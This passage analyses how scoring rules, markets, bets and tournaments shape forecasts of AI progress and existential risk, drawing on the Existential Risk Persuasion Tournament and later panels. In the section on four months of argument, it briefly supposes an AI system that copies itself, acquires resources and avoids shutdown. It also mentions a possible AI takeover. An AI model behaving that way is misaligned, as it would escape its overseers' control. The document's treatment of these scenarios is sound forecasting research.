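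A forecaster's sincerity is therefore a better defence of that forecaster than of the forecasts that reach the public. It is also unclear how much of the pattern on Metaculus comes from incentives. Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to receive their scores either as soon as a question resolves or on a fixed date, then compare the two groups' forecasts on the same questions. If the forecasts were the same, impatience for points would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

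## Rewards paid before the outcome is known

Forecasters who won't live to see 2100, or who would collect nothing if humanity died out, need a reward that arrives sooner. An organiser can score them against something other than the outcome, such as other people's forecasts, next year's consensus or a smaller, earlier event. Forecasters can also trade or bet with each other, so that money changes hands before the deadline. Each method creates its own incentives, and some reward people for hiding what they believe.

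### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another group. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. The organiser pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median, and can do so within days, even for a question about 2100. Everyone receives the money at the same time whatever happens later, so forecasters have no reason to favour early dates out of impatience, and they don't have to survive a catastrophe to be paid.

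People rewarded for agreeing may settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. Zero takes no work, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three expect it, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. Karger and colleagues' solution requires everyone to know that at least one of them, say Anna, will always do the work, and to believe that people who do the work reach the same answer. To win, Bob and Charlie must then do the work too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly says, informally, that if each team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

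### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the last day of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid cases in New York. Participants gave five figures for each question, the values they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

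The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Middle figure only | All five figures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle figure, people who predicted the superforecasters did as well as people who predicted reality, and both groups beat the control group. On all five figures, the people who predicted the superforecasters did slightly worse than those who predicted reality, and the difference was statistically significant.

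That second comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the measure rewards overconfidence. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five figures. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who said 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 has an error of 1,125. Someone who said 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 has an error of 135, although she gave less than a 5% chance to a temperature that low. The people predicting superforecasters may have scored worse simply because they were less confident. They typically gave wider ranges than the people predicting outcomes on eight of the ten questions, and equally wide ranges on the other two.

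The experiment was also a favourable test because the answers were less than four weeks away and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. It therefore shows that people can try to match an accurate panel's forecasts without losing much accuracy, but not what happens when the panel can't be scored against real outcomes either.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records predicted how many Americans would die of Covid that year and the next. They also predicted how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a national mask mandate. No outcome could settle those hypothetical questions, so Karger and colleagues paid everyone according to how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams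 ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

The forecasters agreed with each other, but their forecasts of total deaths could be checked against the outcome, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and a typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance to a total above 300,000. By 29 September, with three months left, the total had reached almost 317,000. This doesn't prove that reciprocal scoring caused the errors, because no comparison team worked for accuracy alone and both errors concerned the same pandemic.

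After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by an average of 15%. Seven also described a form of herding that the rule rewarded, in which they used their own team's median as a good proxy for the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

### Whether choosing an accurate target prevents herding

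Suppose reciprocal scoring applies to the forecaster from earlier sections, whose honest date of mid-2037 is halfway between her own evidence (2030) and the consensus (2045). She has to predict the median forecast of a team whose members have their own, equally good evidence. She expects that evidence to point to mid-2037 on average, and she expects honest forecasters to average it with the consensus, so she predicts spring 2041. But they are predicting her team's median in the same way, so they will also shade their forecasts towards 2045. Each round of this reasoning moves everyone closer to the consensus, until they all forecast 2045 and their forecasts no longer reflect any of their private evidence.

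A wish to be right limits the damage. Karger and colleagues' own model gives forecasters a penalty for missing the truth as well as one for missing the average forecast. Their model predicts honesty, but it assumes that forecasters start with no public information at all. If we add a public consensus, and the second penalty is k times as heavy as the first, a forecaster whose honest weight on her own evidence is h will give it a weight of

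h / (1 + k(1 − h)).

In the example, h is one half. The forecaster reports mid-2037 if there is no penalty for disagreement (k = 0), 2040 if the two penalties are equal, and mid-2042 if the penalty for disagreement is four times as heavy. A larger prize for agreement encourages people to work harder but also to hide more of what they find.

The remedy is to make sure that the other team has the same evidence. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it and will share it with teammates, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so she should take it into account. But if each person has a 1% chance, the team will miss the article 61% of the time. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model may know something that nobody on the other team can find out,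 and this rule gives her the best score if she ignores it.

Choosing the target group for its accuracy helps when forecasters trust that group. Someone who believes that AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, and learns that an excellent panel says 1%, may conclude that she was wrong and honestly report a number near 1%. But she may think that the panel's record on elections and wars doesn't carry over to AI, in which case she still believes 10% and is rewarded for saying 1%. Likewise, a sceptic scored against a panel of alarmed specialists would be rewarded for reporting a higher risk than he believes. A panel's accuracy on short-range questions can't settle these disagreements, because the forecasters doubt that it applies to AI.

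### The proposal for existential risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests a partial solution called shadowing. With each question that won't resolve for years, the organiser also asks forecasters to predict the other team's median answer. The organiser can quickly reward the second answer, and forecasters can use the first to disagree. A forecaster can give 10% as her own belief and 1% as her prediction of the other team's median, and readers can see the difference. But she is paid only for the 1%, so the organiser still depends on her honesty and effort for the 10%, which is the number the organiser most wants. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used reciprocal scoring on its long-range questions.

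The proposal extends the method to other things that outcomes can't settle, including which policies would reduce a risk most and which questions are worth asking. In one variant, teams try to persuade each other, and an explanation earns credit only if it moves the other team's forecasts closer to what then happens. This protects against rhetoric better than rewarding agreement alone, but only on questions that resolve.

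Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect forecasts under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons than ordinary forecasts, because people will be more careful if they know they will be scored. They call this a projection, and admit that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also insist that neither team should be able to guess the other's opinions without studying the question. That condition is hard to meet for AI risk, because anyone can get a rough idea of what superforecasters think from their published medians.

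### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec published a different way of rewarding people for unverifiable answers in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. She scores well if her own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For answer k, this part of her score is

log₂(xₖ / ȳₖ),

where xₖ is the share of people who chose k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. She also receives a positive multiple of the sum, over all answers, of xₖ log₂(yₖ/xₖ), where yₖ is her own prediction. This second part is zero if she predicts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

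The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. Everyone at first thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of a large group would say yes. Someone whose answer is yes then thinks the higher share is more likely and expects 50% to say yes, while someone whose answer is no expects 33%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score has these expected values, in bits.

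| Her real opinion | If she says yes | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.16 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.40 | +0.07 |

A minority opinion can therefore earn a good score, which reciprocal scoring doesn't allow. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But the proof assumes a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same information, and people from rival camps in the AI debate may not. The method also rewards sincerity rather than knowledge, so a sincere but badly overconfident group, whether it predicts doom or safety, can earn as much as a well-calibrated one.

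### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays out without ever learning the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and revise the probability once. After each revision, a random draw decides whether the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

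r log₂(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the forecast she found, q is the one she left, and r is the final forecast. This is an ordinary market scoring rule with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If she raises the probability from 5% to 20% and the market closes at 30%, she gains 0.43 bits. If it falls back to 5%, she loses 0.14.

Two simpler designs fail. If the organiser compares her with someone who can't see her forecast, she does best by moving her forecast towards what everybody knew beforehand, as in the reciprocal scoring example. If the other person can see it, she may exaggerate to make him more certain, since two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two cautious ones. Srinivasan and colleagues instead compare her with someone who has so much additional evidence that her report hardly affects him. If each forecaster has an independent clue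 that is right 70% of the time, their formula requires 45 later forecasters to guarantee that her best prediction of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her belief.

If everyone repeats the opening number, they earn only the flat fees, so making no effort pays less than it does under reciprocal scoring. The result depends on the clues being independent given the truth, and on everyone reasoning perfectly from the same starting point. Forty-five people who have read the same three reports on AI don't supply 45 independent clues, so the final forecast could be a poor substitute for the truth.

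### Scoring today's forecast against next year's

An organiser can also wait a year and then score a forecast about 2050 by comparing it with the current consensus. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) include this among several interim scores for the worldwide forecasting platform they propose in *Save 2050*. They haven't tested it, and they say such scores should be labelled provisional.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting the consensus she expects next year. This equals her own belief if she expects next year's forecasters to know everything she knows now and to use it well, because if she could predict which way new evidence would move them, she would already have changed her own belief. If she expects them to learn slowly, the two numbers differ. Someone who believes 20% when the consensus is 5%, and who expects the consensus to move a third of the way towards her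 view within a year, should report 10%. If she expects a recent scare to exaggerate everyone's fears for a while, she should report a higher probability than she believes. She can also campaign to move the consensus and be rewarded if she succeeds, even if the real risk hasn't changed.

Scoring forecasters every year reduces their incentive to report a 0% chance of extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly across that period. She collects next year's score only if humanity survives until then, in which case the remaining risk will be 9.1%. If she expects next year's forecasts to be honest, her best report now is 9.1%.

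But next year's forecasters need a reason to be honest too. If each year's forecasters are scored against the next year's, and the last ones against the outcome, the last ones again do best to say 0%. Forecasters the year before should then say 0% as well, and so on back to the present. Sincere people would break this chain by reporting what they believe, but the scores give them no reason to. Paying the last forecasters a flat fee, as in the self-resolving market, removes their reason to lie but doesn't reward them for putting effort into their forecasts.

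### Milestones and smaller disasters

Scores against real events are harder to distort, so another approach is to find events that resolve soon and say something about the distant question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to build trees of such events. One of their illustrations begins with whether AI will pass a demanding programming test by 2030, continues to economic growth by 2045, and ends with existential catastrophe by 2070. They rate each early event by how far it would move people's later forecasts, compared with how much forecasters disagree:

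evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts with and without the event ÷ average standard deviation of those forecasts.

When a panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 12% if AI passes the test and 4% if it doesn't, the difference is eight points. With a standard deviation of four points in both cases, the ratio is 2. If the panel considered the result of a baseball championship instead of the test, the ratio would be close to zero.

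A high ratio shows that forecasters think an event matters, but they may be wrong. The test result will show whether AI passed, not whether passing makes catastrophe more likely. Two people who gave AI the same probability of passing get the same score, even if one thinks a pass would triple the danger and the other thinks it would change nothing. Rewards for milestones therefore identify people who are good at predicting AI progress, but many disagreements about catastrophe are about what that progress would lead to.

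The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project whose members include Philip Tetlock, forecasts harm more directly. According to Harford, its AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe from any cause. Using AI forecasters avoids the human concern for jobs and fame, but they learn from human-written text and so may reproduce human biases.

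Even if the smaller losses happen often enough to test these forecasts, applying the results to the largest losses requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least a thousand people happen once a decade on average. A disaster that kills 800 million people is larger than a thousand-death accident by almost six factors of ten.

| Each tenfold increase in deaths makes disasters rarer by | Expected disasters killing 800 million or more, per decade |
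|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.017 |
| 3 times | 0.0015 |
| 5 times | 0.000075 |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, though all three agree on the accidents that anyone could use to score them. The largest disasters may not fit any such pattern. An AI takeover might come without a series of smaller disasters first, and a few early accidents might frighten governments into preventing it.

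### Long-dated prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market can profit before the outcome is known by selling when the price moves in their favour. The weakness of these markets over long periods is that traders' money earns nothing while they wait. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. She thinks the event has a 60% chance, so she expects to make 20%. That is an excellent return if the contract resolves tomorrow, but over five years it comes to 3.7% a year, and a bond paying 4% would earn her more with much less risk.

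The two sides bear unequal costs. When the price is 20 cents, a bet on the event ties up 20 cents per contract, while a bet against it ties up 80 cents. The table's figures apply to traders who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, hold their contracts until they settle and care only about average returns.

| Years until the market settles | Belief needed to bet on the event at 20 cents | Lowest price at which someone certain it won't happen would bet against it |
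|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 3.8 cents |
| 5 | 24% | 18 cents |
| 24 | 51% | 61 cents |

In a market on an AI catastrophe by 2050, traders who were sure that there would be no catastrophe could have no reason to correct the price even if it rose to 60 cents. More generally, long-dated markets overprice unlikely events, because betting against them becomes unattractive first, and underprice likely ones. Page and Clemen found this pattern in 2013 in more than 500,000 trades on the Intrade exchange, with biases that Maresca puts at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Part of the bias could instead arise because traders usually have less information about distant events.

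The two largest prediction markets now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Few long-running markets have settled since then, so Maresca simulated the policy with AI language models as traders. He ran markets that settled in either four days or two years, with and without interest. He gave the traders the same amount of information in both periods and compared prices with a known true probability.

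The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in an earlier theoretical model. But the wait led traders to put 16.9% of their wealth into the market instead of 74.9%. Paying interest raised that share to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy.

Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem and that interest is a very effective remedy, mainly because it brings traders back. The result is encouraging for markets lasting a year or two, but many AI forecasts cover much longer periods. Maresca also acknowledges that AI traders may behave more rationally than people. Interest doesn't help much if traders can earn more elsewhere. Someone who could earn 7% a year in shares, and receives 4% on a contract that settles in 24 years, would bet against an event she knew wouldn't happen only if the event's price were at least about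 49 cents.

A prediction market on human extinction can't work, however much interest it pays traders on their stakes. A contract that pays out if everyone dies is worthless to its owner whether or not extinction happens, so nobody has a reason to hold it to the end, and people who want to bet on survival have no one to trade with.

### Bets in which the pessimist collects first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the pessimist gets his money at the start and repays it with a bonus if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI he would regard as unaligned with human interests hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. A sum that doubles in 13 years grows by

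2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

a year above inflation.

It is tempting to read these terms as even odds, since Caplan risks $100 to win $100. That would be right only if money in 2017 were worth the same as money in 2030. Suppose that Caplan could instead earn a safe return of r a year above inflation, and let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time. The bet matches his alternative when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)¹³.

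| Return available elsewhere, above inflation | Chance of catastrophe at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The lender gains on average if the true chance is below the figure in the right-hand column, and the borrower gains if it is above. Each has to use his own rate, which for the borrower is the cost of getting money some other way. Someone who would otherwise borrow at 8% above inflation gains from these terms even if he thinks AI is harmless. Someone who can borrow from a bank at 3% should refuse them even if he is very worried about AI, because he wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended either.

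The break-even chance of catastrophe also depends on how likely the borrower is to repay if the world survives. At a 2% return, it falls from 35% to 28% if the lender sees a 10% chance that the borrower will die, go bankrupt or refuse to pay. A borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment, so the most sincere pessimists may be the riskiest to lend to. The lender could demand a house as security, but requiring the borrower to set the cash aside would defeat the purpose of the bet.

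The pessimist must also have a use for the money before the predicted catastrophe. An extra $100 means little to someone who already has savings to spend, but a lot to someone who believes that spending it now could prevent the catastrophe. Two equally pessimistic people could therefore demand very different terms. With stakes this small, either might also accept poor terms for the publicity.

These complications matter most for the probabilities that people usually argue about. On a ten-year bet with a safe return of 2% above inflation, the break-even interest rate is 2.1% a year if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 3.1% if it is 10%, and 9.3% if it is 50%. Going from a 1% risk to a 10% risk raises the rate by only one percentage point, which is often less than ordinary differences in borrowing costs.

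## What tournaments and expert panels show about AI forecasts

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels are the most direct evidence of how well people forecast AI. Their organisers have used many of the rewards described so far, including scores, prizes and payments for predicting other people's forecasts. Most AI questions that have resolved are about what AI systems can do, and very few are about the harm they might cause.

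### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear war and other dangers, and asked them 172 questions about the coming years and the rest of the century.

The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts in the same teams, and in the last stage participants read other teams' arguments.

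The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. On distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, and gave prizes for good written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a further bonus for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The prediction requirement was meant to keep the bonus from going to rhetoric alone, but it may not have been much of a safeguard, because a forecaster who persuades others to adopt her number can also predict their forecasts more easily.

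The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. They thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Outcomes will never do much to settle this disagreement, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

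Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might have raised their estimates.

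### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill did not produce the intended consensus. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, they described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. If poor discussion was the problem, better discussion should have narrowed the gap.

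The institute tested this with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about the results. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The groups hardly converged, even though participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end.

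The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce the disagreement between the groups. The best one it found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point. One candidate was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, as they expected, consistency would require them to lower their estimate only slightly, to about 0.09%.

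The groups agreed more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For an outcome such as extinction, or the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing, within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100. The outcomes in the two questions differ somewhat, but much of the dispute seems to be about when AI will become dangerous.

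### Bold about 2100 but not about next year

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made long-range forecasts far higher than everyone else's, but their short-range forecasts did not stand out in this way. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

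Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. Someone forecasting 2100 has much less reason to consider the other side than someone who will be proved right or wrong next year. This would help explain why the groups didn't converge, as careful reasoners with the same evidence might have been expected to. People who search for evidence selectively can end up believing what they say, so the explanation doesn't imply that anyone misreported a belief.

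The same pattern could come from a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late. Suppose two people agree that powerful AI is equally likely to appear in any year from 2030 to 2069. One thinks it would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1%. For simplicity, assume that any catastrophe happens in the year the AI appears.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
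|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 2050 | 13% | 0.5% |
| 2100 | 25% | 1% |

These two people agree completely about 2024 but differ by 24 points about 2100, though neither is responding to any incentive. The tournament's results look similar, in that the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators.

Believing that the danger will come late doesn't explain why the worried participants overestimated everyone else's forecasts. Perhaps they judged other people by their friends and colleagues, or thought their evidence was so strong that others must have accepted it too. The lack of feedback also affects sceptics. A sceptic who says 0.1% for 2100 is just as safe from embarrassment as someone who says 25%. The median superforecaster's figure for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was one in a million.

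The existing results can't separate these explanations. An experiment might do so if researchers told a random half of the forecasters that they would have to defend their long-range forecasts in public every year. If people are careless because feedback is years away, those forecasters should become less bold, whether they forecast high or low risk. If they expect the danger to come late, being told this should make little difference.

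### The first scored questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
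|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the results aren't four separate tests.

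Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and again the experts were further off. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

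Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had failed the same kind of test decades earlier. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

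### Other contests and panels

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a well-known contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores over the next four years. For June 2022, they expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, and it scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. Open Philanthropy, a funder, had commissioned a larger set of 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019. Of these, 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

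More recent forecasters knew about these misses, and some still underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the LEAP panel forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

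That miss is smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The result suggests that the experts' forecast was too low, but it is too imprecise to show that they were off by exactly four years.

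LEAP's members have since raised their expectations. In 2025 and in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In 2022, the superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts about AI benchmarks.

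Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also scores forecasts by people who already expect rapid progress. It analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

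| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

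Even these forecasters underestimated three of the six. They underestimated revenue badly, perhaps partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. They overestimated public concern threefold. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the coming year about as accurately as those who expected them later, and the small difference could easily be chance.

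A group's median forecast can be accurate even if each person's range is too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. In 2025, he found that the answers fell outside the ranges much too often. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large as she thinks, her 90% ranges will contain the truth only 59% of the time, and progress will sometimes be slower and sometimes faster than her ranges allow.

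Forecasters have also misjudged how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had disputed earlier claims of this kind in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, arguing that only a fraction of the questions had resolved and that most of those had short horizons.

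### A penalty for alarm alone

Penalizing only forecasts of too much AI progress would have caught some of these errors, such as the predictions for SWE-bench and public concern. It would have missed most of the larger ones, including the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave a gold-level Olympiad result.

Such a penalty would also distort future forecasts. A forecaster who is penalized only when the event doesn't happen does best to say it has no chance of happening, whatever she believes. She has the same incentive when extinction would wipe out her score. If the penalty fell only on people who had underestimated progress, she would do best to say the event was certain.

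Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Someone can correctly predict that AI will win a mathematics medal and be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, because the chance of harm also depends on what people do with AI, how well they control it and how governments respond.

The Epoch AI survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. But the rating is the company's judgement of the harm its models could help people cause, not a measure of harm that has occurred.

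Forecasts of actual harm remain low and mostly untested. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% before the end of the decade and 2% by mid-century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Several of the 2022 tournament's resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which is one reason the no-change formula did so well. Those results slightly favour people who give low probabilities, but they provide little evidence about dangers that most forecasters didn't expect to appear by 2024.

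### What experts think their peers believe

Forecasters can't herd towards a consensus unless they know what it is, and experts often don't. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the chance that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer in their own field. Accurate guesses counted towards their pay.

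| Field | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting (7 people) | 30% | 15% |

The AI researchers and policy experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from expressing short timelines, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. They also consider whether participants believed they knew something their peers didn't, or didn't realise that a survey on digital minds would attract people who expect them soon.

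Another possibility is that participants had only a vague idea of their own field's opinion and guessed something moderate. The guesses in the table ranged only from 30% to 42%, while the true medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. That would explain why the forecasters erred in the other direction, though with only seven of them, the error may be due to chance.

If social pressure is the cause, it can sustain itself. Suppose everyone in a field privately estimates a probability of 50% but thinks the consensus is 32%. If each person publicly moves halfway towards the supposed consensus, they all say 41%. Each person who hears this will wrongly conclude that her colleagues are more cautious than she is.

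The worried participants in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake and overestimated how worried other people were. A forecaster who believes that everyone secretly agrees with her may feel little pressure to moderate her views, while one who wrongly thinks she is alone may keep quiet.

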